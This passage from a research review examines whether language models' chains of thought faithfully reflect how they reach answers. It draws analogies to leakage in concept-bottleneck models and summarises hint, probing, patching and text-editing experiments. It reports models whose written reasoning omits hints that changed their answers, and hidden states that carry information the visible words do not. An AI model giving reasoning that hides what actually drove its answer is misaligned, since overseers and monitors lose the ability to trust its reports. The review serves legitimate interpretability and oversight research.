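A reader sees the probability, while the label predictor receives the mixed vector. With 16 entries per vector, the 112 bird concepts become 1,792 numbers. Rounding the probabilities would not stop leakage, because the network computes the "present" vector from the image. That vector can differ between the two species in the earlier example even if "dark wing" has a probability of 1 for both. The hidden states behind a chain of thought can similarly pass along information that the text doesn't show, because the answer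 can draw on them as well as on the words.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted the vectors to retain more information about the input than single numbers can, so that an incomplete concept list would not reduce accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues respond that the extra capacity may amplify leakage and make these models less interpretable than ordinary ones. The measurements in *Measuring What Matters* fit that concern, since the concept embedding model scored 0.098, nearly twice the ordinary model's score.

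In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) treat the amount of bypassing as something developers can adjust. They add a training penalty for relying on the side channel, which makes predictions easier to interpret but may reduce accuracy.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The paper distinguishes two forms of leakage within a concept's representation. The representation of "dark wing" leaks if it carries more information than the true wing colour does about another concept, such as beak shape (inter-concept leakage), or about the species (task leakage). A bypass is a separate route that gives the label predictor information from outside the named concepts.

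Concept lists tend to be incomplete because annotating concepts is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Lists generated by language models also tend to leave out relevant information. To be accurate, a model then has to get the missing information from the input in some other way.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and each concept's own contribution stays in a part of the representation that a user can identify and change. To encourage this, training also penalizes the label error that remains after every named concept is set to its true value.

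The main test kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A leaky model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3% of species correctly, while an independently trained model with very little leakage identified 47.6%. The two models recognised the named concepts almost equally well. Given one photograph with a concept and one without, each would score the one with the concept higher about 94% of the time.

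Espinosa Zarlenga then compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two low-leakage models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the low-leakage model. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the well-trained leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as a model that researchers already regard as interpretable.

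This is good evidence that leakage need not displace the named concepts, but it does not show that those concepts account for the leaky model's predictions. Hundreds of smaller weights on unlabelled units can together outweigh the five largest. Most of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably comes from those units, and in these cases the named concepts would not explain why the model chose the species.

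Espinosa Zarlenga replies that, when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the bird's real species with the model's output, which depends only on the concept values if they are hard. The reply is more convincing as a practical argument that a partial explanation of an accurate model can be more useful than a full explanation of one that is wrong half the time.

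The paper also accepts that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrected concepts when the concept list is incomplete. It sets aside the risk that leaked information includes spurious cues, on the grounds that all neural networks share this problem. But spurious cues are among the things an explanation most needs to reveal to a reader who wants to know what a label is based on.

Because of leakage, we need separate evidence, such as the tests with a single concept or with irrelevant ones, to establish what concept values mean, even when the architecture guarantees that the label is predicted only through them. A chain of thought needs the same kind of evidence. Forcing a language model to answer from its text alone would close the direct path from input to answer, but it would not make the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

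## What the answer can read besides the written words

In an ordinary transformer, information from the question can reach the answer by two routes that do not depend on the written words, so the first premise, that everything the answer takes from the question passes through the text, may not hold. Suppose again that a model assessing a loan writes "The applicant's income is too low." When it generates "Refuse," attention can retrieve the keys and values stored at the postcode in the question. It can also retrieve those stored at the word "income" in the text. These may carry information about the postcode, even though the word itself does not, because the model could attend to the postcode when it computed them.

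Masking the question from the answer, as Jia and colleagues do to test completeness, blocks only one of the two routes. The answer can still read H, the hidden states at the text's positions. The routes are easy to confuse because both begin at the question and neither is visible in the text.

### How much a word and a hidden state can hold

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A hidden state of 4,000 sixteen-bit numbers has room for 64,000 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much. A 200-token question contains at most about 3,300 bits, so a single hidden state could hold the whole question 19 times over. When generating the answer, the model can also attend to keys and values from every layer at every position in the text.

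The calculation shows that the words put no meaningful limit on what H could carry, but only experiments can show what it does carry. A hidden state is a fixed function of the question and the text so far, so everything in it derives from them. Much of its capacity may go to information with no bearing on the answer, and the model can use only what its later layers have learned to extract.

### Normal answering, masking and re-encoding

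Three experimental conditions give the answer access to different things:

| Condition | Attention to the question | Hidden states formed with the question in view | Words of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question masked from the answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Re-encoding | No | No | Yes |

Normal answering corresponds to p(A | Q, T). It shows what the model does in practice, but not where the answer got its information.

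When the question is masked, the model can still use H to answer, and H depends on both Q and T. A masked measurement written as p(A | T) would therefore be better described as p(A | H), since it doesn't measure the effect of the text alone. In the two-bit example, suppose the model writes u and answers v. With the question masked, it might still retrieve v from the hidden state at the written digit. The answer would then stay the same and the text would appear complete, even though the words leave out v, a full bit of information.

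Re-encoding runs a fresh forward pass on the written words alone. The model would receive the digit u but could only guess v. This pass must exclude the question, because a model given both the question and the text would recompute the same hidden states, apart from rounding.

A worse answer after re-encoding can still have more than one cause. The text may lack information that H contained, or the model may respond poorly to a text that has no question, as in the Paris example. Models are also rarely trained on such input, although some training methods, including CASE and Markovian training, are designed to make the text alone sufficient for the answer.

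### What hidden states carry in practice

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the same words with and without the hidden states that originally accompanied them. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each. Software then removes the finished block from the key-value cache, so later tokens can attend only to the question, the summaries and the current block. The model writes each summary while it can still attend to the block, and the summary's keys and values stay in the cache.

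In a second condition, the software discarded the cache after each summary and recomputed it from only the question and the summaries. The summary's words stayed the same, but its hidden states no longer reflected the block. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

Kontonis and colleagues then looked for specific content in the hidden states. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and trained a probe, a small classifier, to recover the digits from the summary's keys and values. The summary's words were unrelated to the passcode, but the probe still identified 65% of the digits in Qwen3-8B and 71% in Qwen3-32B, where guessing would give 10%. From the next summary, which could not attend to the block, it identified 27% and 23%, respectively. From a summary that came before the passcode, it did no better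 than guessing.

These results show that hidden states can hold far more than the words at their positions. They are less direct evidence that hidden states carry information from the question, because the question stayed visible throughout and the hidden information came from earlier reasoning. The model had also trained only with the richer hidden states, so part of the 15-point drop with recomputed ones may reflect unfamiliar input. The passcode experiment avoids that problem, but a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information.

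*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) comes closer to masking a question by examining models whose cache keeps only the most recent tokens. A code in the prompt remained usable after its keys and values had left the cache, because later positions had retained information about it. The paper cautions that this does not show how much of the prompt survives or that a model will reliably use this route.

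Hidden states can also affect an answer when the words at their positions mean nothing. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a model recalls facts and does arithmetic with them across a row of dots. The researchers transplanted the keys and values at the dots from one problem into another that differed in a single fact. In one set of 405 pairs, this raised the first problem's answer from 88th to 18th in the model's ranking. Transplanting only the 12 positions where that fact was most often decodable produced 93% of the shift. The dots were the same before and after the transplant, so the words cannot explain the change.

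In ordinary reasoning, hidden states may contain useful information even when the text is wrong. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) used grade-school math problems from GSM8K. It took the hidden state at one token of a chain of thought and inserted it into a run in which the model was answering the same question directly. The insertion could lead to a correct answer even when the original chain was incorrect.

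Inserted states taken from verbs and names of things often led the model to write out correct reasoning, while states from mathematical tokens more often led it straight towards an answer, which was rarely correct. Some of the transplants may therefore have worked by starting a new chain of thought, even if the inserted state didn't contain the solution.

### Hints that the text does not mention

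Hint experiments test whether something in the question can change the answer without appearing in the written reasoning. As in Jia and colleagues' check of their measures, the experimenter adds a hint to a question and, if the answer changes, looks for the hint in the reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically changed models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

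*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, extended the test to models trained to reason at length. The news article *Reasoning for No Reason* describes six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Some were innocent, such as a user remarking "I think the answer is (A)," while others were statements that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system containing the answer. When a model gave the hinted answer, another model checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

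Young used the same kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights and 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. In the 10,276 runs where a hint influenced the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that referred to an earlier answer least often, at 35.5%. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

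The rates also depend on how researchers detect an acknowledgment. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 runs gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to a person's opinion, agreement between methods was in some cases barely better than chance.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, distinguishes between the reasoning text and the response that a user sees. He examined 10,506 runs in which a model chose the hinted wrong option:

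| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning text and final response | 32.4% |
| Final response only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A person who read only the final response would therefore miss many influences that the reasoning text mentions. The 11.8% probably underestimates hidden influence because it comes from a keyword search. The keywords included "sequence," "source" and "consistent," which a model may well use when answering a science question without referring to any hint. On the other hand, the 10,506 runs may include some in which the model would have chosen the same wrong option anyway.

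A chain of thought that never mentions a hint can still pass on part of the hint's influence, as Zaman and Srivastava's experiments on the professor hint showed. They also found that the share passing through the text depends on the hint. When metadata in the prompt stated the answer, most of the influence generally bypassed the text. But when black squares marked the correct options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question, most of it went through the text.

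Their "direct effect" combines both routes around the words. They added the hint to the question and kept the text unchanged, but the model processed that text with the hint in its context. The hint could therefore reach the answer directly from the question or through H, and the measurement cannot separate the two.

Hint experiments are good evidence that answers can depend on things a reader would not learn from the text, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. A hint gives the model an answer it can copy, as *Reasoning for No Reason* points out, whereas many real questions contain no such shortcut.

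### Answers that a probe can find early

Another test looks for the answer in the model's hidden states from before it writes its reasoning. If the answer is already there, the model might give it regardless of what it then writes.

In Gemma-2 9B, a language model from Google, linear probes can often predict a yes-or-no answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any text. The probes work well on questions such as whether a sentence about a sports player is plausible, but perform poorly on a task that requires logical deduction.

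Researchers also steered Gemma by pushing its hidden states towards the opposite answer. In 34 of 69 responses to the sports questions, the model wrote true statements that did not support its answer. In another 31, it wrote false statements that supported its answer, such as that bicycle kicks are common in basketball. The first pattern suggests that the hidden states influenced the answer directly, and the second suggests that they influenced it through the text. But the steering continued while the model generated its answer, so it could have changed the answer directly. A mismatch between text and answer during steering does not show that the model bypasses its text without steering.

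Multi-step arithmetic gives the opposite result. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" They trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, the best probe for B was correct on 50.5% of problems of this form, and the best probe for A on 17.9%. After the reasoning began, the best probes for both variables were correct every time. In eight other models too, probes could read the values reliably only as the model worked through the problem.

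Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching, which replaces hidden states from one run with those from another. They kept the written text fixed and inserted states from a problem with different numbers. Inserting them at the text's positions could change the answer to that of the other problem. For example, the model could answer as if B were 6 while the visible text contained "B = 5". Inserting them at the question's positions had little effect.

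Once the model had written its steps, its answers to these problems relied very little on attention to the question. The experiment does not show that the answer came from the words alone, because the patches acted on H. In a normal run, the written 5 and the hidden state at its position agree, so either could explain the result. These problems are also unusually easy to answer from the text of the chain, because it repeats every equation needed.

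Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found both patterns in much larger models. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from an unfinished chain of thought:

- A probe combined information from the hidden states at many positions.
- The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
- Another language model, acting as a monitor, read the text and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

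On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues summarised the difference by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose as the text grew. A value near zero means that they rose at similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on GPQA-Diamond's harder questions, accuracy from that model's hidden states and accuracy from its text rose at noticeably different rates.

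The early text may have been relevant even though the monitor started making predictions late, because a passage can contribute to an answer well before it indicates one. Boppana and colleagues allowed the monitor to withhold a prediction so that it would not work out the answer from its own knowledge.

There is better evidence that much of the text on easy questions was unnecessary. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that probes can reliably detect when a model settles on its final answer, across several model families.

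An answer that a probe can find early may still change as the model writes. In the responses Boppana and colleagues studied, passages in which the model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation appeared almost only where the probe also showed large shifts between answers. These passages therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty. It is less clear that they cause the shifts, because the results were inconsistent on whether the two occurred at the same moment.

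A model may use its text even if its answer never changes. It might have "mild" available as soon as it reads the question about the climate of France's capital, write that the capital is Paris, and then derive "mild" again from that sentence. Early availability shows that the model could have answered without the text, but determining whether it did requires an intervention.

### The causal-bypass study

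Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tried to measure how much an answer depends on the chain-of-thought text. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with and without a chain of thought. They then replaced the hidden states at the text's positions with matching states from the run without it, and recorded how far the log-probability of a fixed reference answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the text.

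If Δ_T is the fall from patching the text's positions and Δ_O the fall from patching other positions, the mediated influence of the text is

M = max(0, Δ_T − Δ_O) / (Δ_T + Δ_O)

A rise in log-probability counts as a fall of zero, and the denominator has a tiny minimum value to prevent division by zero. The bypass score is 1 − M. If patching the text lowers the log-probability by 3 and patching other positions lowers it by 1, M is 2/4, or 0.5.

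Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report a mean influence of 0.166. Influence was zero on both question-answering prompts and reached 0.56 on one of the three logic prompts. They conclude that bypass, in which the model produces its answer largely independently of its text, is the dominant regime.

The experiment cannot support that conclusion. The results for individual prompts cover only eight cases, two of them question-answering. They have an average of 0.142 and a maximum of 0.564, whereas the summary gives an average of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375. The small sample is a bigger problem than this discrepancy, but the discrepancy makes the headline figure harder to interpret. A model this small may also use its text quite differently from one trained to reason at length.

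The bypass score can be misleading. If patching the text and patching other positions both lower the log-probability by 3, M is zero and the bypass score is 1, even though the answer depends on the text's hidden states. This may have happened with one logic prompt and one question-answering prompt, which had an M of zero but showed large falls in the control condition. The researchers attribute those falls to general fragility.

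The reference answers were also very unlikely before any patching. Their log-probabilities ranged from about −12 to −25. If these are natural logarithms, even the most likely answer had a probability of less than one in 200,000. Changes in the probability of such an answer may be only weak evidence of which answer the model would give.

The results for individual layers are more favourable to the text. On two of the three arithmetic prompts and two of the three logic prompts, influence in some layers reached 1, the highest possible score. Averaging across layers hid this on the two arithmetic prompts, whose mean influences were only 0.08 and 0.125.

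### When the test changes the route

Patching and editing can also alter the process they are supposed to measure. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker et al., 2026) showed this with GPT-OSS-20B on three-digit addition. In its text, the model adds one digit at a time, as in "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541." The researchers changed one digit, so that the second step began "611 + 30," and recorded whether the model continued with 641 or 541.

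When Kang and colleagues altered a digit in the written reasoning, the model followed the altered digit only 21.1% of the time, which would normally suggest that it made little use of that part of the text. They suspected that the model had detected the inconsistency and shifted its attention elsewhere, so they recorded its attention patterns on 20 unaltered problems and imposed those patterns on the altered ones. The model then followed the altered digit 73.3% of the time. When they imposed patterns from other altered problems instead, the rate was 14.7%, so merely fixing the attention pattern does not explain the increase.

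The effect also depended on the layer. Replacing the hidden states in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered sum, while replacing them in earlier or later layers mostly left the original sum unchanged. After an early change, the model may still have enough layers left to redirect its attention, and a late change may come after the model has determined the result.

This is a serious problem for studies that conclude a model bypasses its text because patching has little effect, since the model may rely on the text until someone disturbs it. The 73.3% comes from forcing the model to attend to a digit it would otherwise have avoided, so it isn't a clean measure of normal reliance either. Kang and colleagues studied only one kind of task, and most of the other steps they examined showed a weaker effect.

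A model that ignores the altered digit and writes 541 must get the correct value from somewhere else. It could recompute the sum from the question or retrieve it from the hidden states, but it could also use the "511" still written in the previous step. A weak response to one altered digit therefore does not show that the model used information from outside its written text.

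## What happens to the answer when a concept or a sentence is changed

The second premise requires that a model compute its answer from its chain-of-thought text. Only changing the text can show whether it does, because the transcript looks the same whether or not the model uses it. Researchers run a similar test on concept-bottleneck models by changing a concept value. Those results are easier to interpret because the concept values are the label predictor's only input.

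### Correcting a concept

Suppose sunset light makes a crow's wings look red, and the network g gives the photograph −1 for black wings and 2 for red wings. With the invented weights from the earlier example, these two concepts contribute 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −4 to the crow's total and (−1) × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 5 to the red bird's. If the other concepts favour neither species, the model labels the photograph as the red bird. A person who spots the mistake can change the scores to 3 for black wings and −4 for red wings. The contributions become 10 for the crow and −11 for the red bird, and the label changes to crow.

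Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. On the knee x-rays, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the sequential and joint models before correction, but the most accurate once all ten findings had their true values, as expected, since its label predictor had learned from true values. A joint model trained with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true findings, because its predicted concept values had not matched them well. Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was linear, although the linear and nonlinear versions had been about equally accurate beforehand. A model's accuracy before correction therefore does not show how well it will respond to corrections.

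More recent models also improve when someone supplies information about the concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the score of every concept known to be present in an image. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the bird data. On the bird data, the change corrected 61% of the wrong labels but made 10% of the right ones wrong.

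Whether corrections help depends heavily on where the concepts come from. In *Measuring What Matters*, models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types using features such as the shape of their feet. The researchers wrote the rule that determines the type, so they know exactly which concepts matter. They compared several concept lists and replaced predicted values with the labels in each dataset:

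| Source of the concepts | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy with every uncertain concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Features that annotators would list | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotators' list, with labels from an image-matching model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by an image-matching model | 74.2% | 68.4% |

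An ordinary network without a concept layer reached 88%. With corrections, the concept model exceeded that only when its list contained the right concepts. The annotators' list contained the particular foot shapes in the training images, but 40% of the test robots had other shapes, and corrections could not add concepts that were missing from the list.

Leakage explains why corrections reduced accuracy on the three automated lists. The researchers tested this by "correcting" each model with its own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. The rounding changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse, but accuracy fell by an amount similar to the drop from real corrections. The label predictors had therefore been relying on the exact scores, which rounding erased. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), by contrast, models trained with a penalty against leakage became steadily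 more accurate as more groups of concepts were corrected.

Corrections can also be wrong. On the true rule's concepts, a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised accuracy to 88.6% by checking at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by checking every uncertain one. A language model that was right about equally often did not improve accuracy. Its errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

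If a correction leaves the label unchanged, the label predictor's weights show why. For example, two species may have the same weight on a concept, so changing its value moves both totals equally. When the researchers fixed the weight on knees at zero, correcting every concept gained 1 to 2 percentage points instead of about 8. A language model has no comparable weights showing how much each sentence contributes to the answer.

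### Early tests on written reasoning

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning of a language model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, usually after writing three to six sentences. They made four kinds of change:

- **Truncation:** they cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
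- **Inserted mistakes:** another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model then wrote the rest of the reasoning afresh.
- **Paraphrase:** they reworded the beginning of the reasoning and let the model continue.
- **Filler:** they replaced all the reasoning with rows of dots.

In one example, a question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After a planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That was not among the options, which was a reason to check the calculation, but the model kept the mistake and chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

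The effect varied widely between collections. For truncation and inserted mistakes, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning they had kept. Their score is the area above this curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that changed. The last column of the table shows how much the unaltered reasoning improved accuracy.

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
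|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model's answer with no reasoning differed from its answer with the full reasoning more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the easy science questions. An answer can also depend on the reasoning text without being more accurate. Reasoning barely improved accuracy on the logic problems, but changes to the text affected those answers more than answers in any other collection except algebra.

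Paraphrasing the chain of thought barely changed accuracy, which is evidence that the model had not hidden useful information in its exact wording. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, though the model in *Reading Between the Dots* can compute across them.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning, by these tests, on most of the tasks they studied. The models' reasoning was also less faithful on easier addition problems. This is likely because a model relies less on its text when it can answer without it.

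These tests are better at showing that an answer depends on the text than at showing that it does not. The model that inserted the mistakes produced a plausible one at least 80% of the time, so some of the altered sentences may have contained no real error. The original model could also correct the mistake as it wrote the rest of its reasoning. Truncation prevents this, but an unchanged answer after truncation does not show that the model had ignored the missing sentences, because it only shows that the model could answer without them.

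### Three explanations for an unchanged answer

Consider a simple problem from GSM8K. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the question asks how far he runs in total. Suppose a model reasons as follows:

1. "Each session has 3 sprints of 60 metres."
2. "That is 180 metres per session."
3. "With 3 sessions a week, he runs 540 metres."

An experimenter changes 180 to 150 in the second sentence, deletes the third and lets the model continue. If the model relies on the altered number, it will calculate 3 × 150 and answer 450. If it still answers 540, at least three explanations are possible.

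**The model ignores the text.** It might calculate 3 × 3 × 60 from the question and answer 540 no matter how the second sentence is changed. The second premise is then false for this problem, because the answer does not depend on the text.

**The model corrects the error.** It might write "Wait, 3 × 60 is 180, not 150" and continue with the corrected value. The changed text has affected what the model does, but the model can still reject the error by checking the text against the question or redoing the arithmetic. Models can also correct an error without mentioning it, as one did with the triangle's wrong side length in the example from Barez and colleagues.

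**The model recovers the step from another sentence.** The model can still calculate 180 because the information that each session has three sprints of 60 metres is still in the first sentence. The answer depends on the text, but not only on the altered sentence.

A second edit can help separate these explanations. If the experimenter also changes 60 to 50 in the first sentence, the whole text is consistent with 150 metres per session. An answer of 450 would then show that the model uses the text and that, after the first edit, it had recovered the correct figure from the first sentence. If the model still answers 540, it may be ignoring the text or checking it against the question. Asking for the answer immediately would stop the model from writing out a correction, but it could still make one silently.

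The explanations also overlap. A model that detects the error might correct it by using the first sentence again, in which case both the error and the correction come from the text.

A label predictor in a concept-bottleneck model cannot correct an error by going back to the input. Suppose another question is about a runner whose sprints are 50 metres long. "That is 150 metres per session" is correct for her and wrong for James. A predictor that received only this sentence and the number of sessions would have to answer 450 for both runners. A language model also receives the question, so it can answer 450 for her and 540 for James.

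In a concept bottleneck model, replacing the concept values c with c′ gives the label f(c′). With chain-of-thought, replacing the text T with T′ gives an answer drawn from p(A | Q, T′), which can still vary with the question Q.

If a person wrongly sets the crow's wings to red, the label may stay the same, either because other concepts, such as beak shape, point strongly enough to a crow or because wing color has little weight. When f is linear, a reader can check both explanations from the concept values and weights. Designs with a side channel don't allow this check.

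### How current reasoning models recover

Models trained to reason at length often return to the right answer after someone has tampered with their reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine such models with publicly available weights and 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points, from about 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

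| Kind of change | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Meant to be harmless | Paraphrased the reasoning so far, or added a step written by another model |
| Noise | Inserted random characters, or replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Meant to mislead | Added a wrong step, inserted a false mathematical fact, or replaced a step with the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic |

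Each model then continued eight times from the altered text. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the continuations reached the correct answer. In most conditions, the models were robust on nearly every problem. Larger models generally recovered more often, and early changes did more damage than late ones.

In much of this, the models seem to be repairing their reasoning. Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check," were central to recovery. The models also reasoned for longer after noise or misleading changes, in some cases more than tripling the length of the reasoning. They would not need this extra work if they ignored their text.

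Current reasoning models are also good at finding mistakes when asked to. In one test, QwQ-32B, one of the nine models, correctly identified the first wrong step in multi-step arithmetic 90.3% of the time, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4, an older model without reasoning training.

The study by von Recum and colleagues probably overstates how well models would recover on problems near the limit of their ability. It included only problems that all nine models had already solved, so each model had a reasonable chance of succeeding by starting again from the question. Some of the misleading changes may also have been harmless. One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times its original value. The published example of a wrong step gives the new number as both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original, which is correct.

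Paraphrasing was meant to be harmless, but it reduced accuracy. It removed expressions of doubt and shortened the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues may have found a different result because their model wrote only a few sentences and had no comparable training in checking its work. In current reasoning models, a phrase that adds nothing to the argument can still affect whether the model rechecks it.

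How a model was trained also affects how it uses the text. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of model on commonsense and analytical questions: instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests; reasoning models, trained to reason at length; and distilled models, trained to imitate a reasoning model's output. The distilled models relied heavily on their text, while the other two kinds often used it only to justify an answer they had already reached.

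These findings are compatible with the robustness study, in which at least four of the nine models were distilled. A model can depend on its text and still correct a planted error, especially on math problems it can already solve. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that text could steer a model's answer without accurately reflecting its reasoning. A changed answer therefore shows that the text influences the model, but not that the text reliably explains why the model chose its answer.

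### Which parts of the reasoning contribute

Researchers can also measure how each part of the reasoning affects the chance of success, without having to plant errors. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stopped a model partway through its reasoning, let it finish 128 times and counted how often it reached the correct answer. They call this proportion the "potential" of the partial text. If 20% of continuations succeed when started just before a sentence and 70% when started just after it, the model probably solved a difficult part of the problem in that sentence.

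On problems from AIME 2024, the potential often rose sharply over a short passage, in 36% to 62% of the correct chains depending on the model. One such rise came at a step establishing that two variables in the problem had to be equal. Others followed calculations that look trivial to a person. Only 15% to 45% of the chains met the researchers' test for a potential that kept rising, because many included long passages that did not help or that followed a wrong idea.

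Some correct answers depended little on the preceding text. In up to 20% of the correct chains, the potential stayed near zero until the end and then jumped. Bachmann and colleagues found that these answers were almost always guesses, sometimes explicitly described as such in the chain. Such late jumps were most common in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model without reasoning training, and did not occur in Qwen3-32B.

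A passage can be necessary even if the potential stays flat across it. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the model may need to do a long multiplication that it always gets right. Its chance of success is then the same before and after the multiplication, even though the answer depends on the result.

In another experiment, a weaker model received part of a stronger model's reasoning. As little as 20% of the text could enable the weaker model to solve problems it had previously failed. This is good evidence that the words can carry useful reasoning, because the weaker model did not receive the stronger model's hidden states. However, it did receive the question, so the experiment does not show that the words would be enough without it.

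Long reasoning texts are also highly redundant. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the fewest steps that would still let a model solve a mathematics problem. They used only problems that the model usually failed without reasoning, so it was unlikely to be ignoring the text. They also removed steps that gave away the answer on their own, and everything after the point where the model could already answer correctly.

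They then deleted further steps one at a time, keeping a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the set of problems. The researchers had used the model's internal computations to decide which steps to try deleting first, but a random order worked almost as well, leaving 22% to 33%. Many different selections of steps may therefore be enough to reach the same answer.

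The model had to answer immediately after the shortened text, so it could not write out the missing steps. It could still see the question and might have worked out some of them internally. Even so, deleting or altering a single sentence is a weak test of whether a long text matters, because the model could do without most individual steps but usually could not solve these problems without any reasoning.

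### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

Readers usually judge how an argument fits together from what its sentences mean. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) compares such judgments with the effects of deleting steps. Levy and colleagues collected reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 easy GSM8K problems. They chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write the target again after each deletion. If the target's meaning changed substantially, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence.

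They then asked 80 people with university degrees to identify these dependencies in 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which affected the target when deleted. It also showed how the new target would begin after the deletion. The participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with technical backgrounds did no better than others, nor did people who had used AI more often.

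At least half of the participants chose the same sentence on 25 of the questions, but that choice was correct on only 40% of them. Participants were more accurate with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with reasoning from Qwen3-32B (20.9%).

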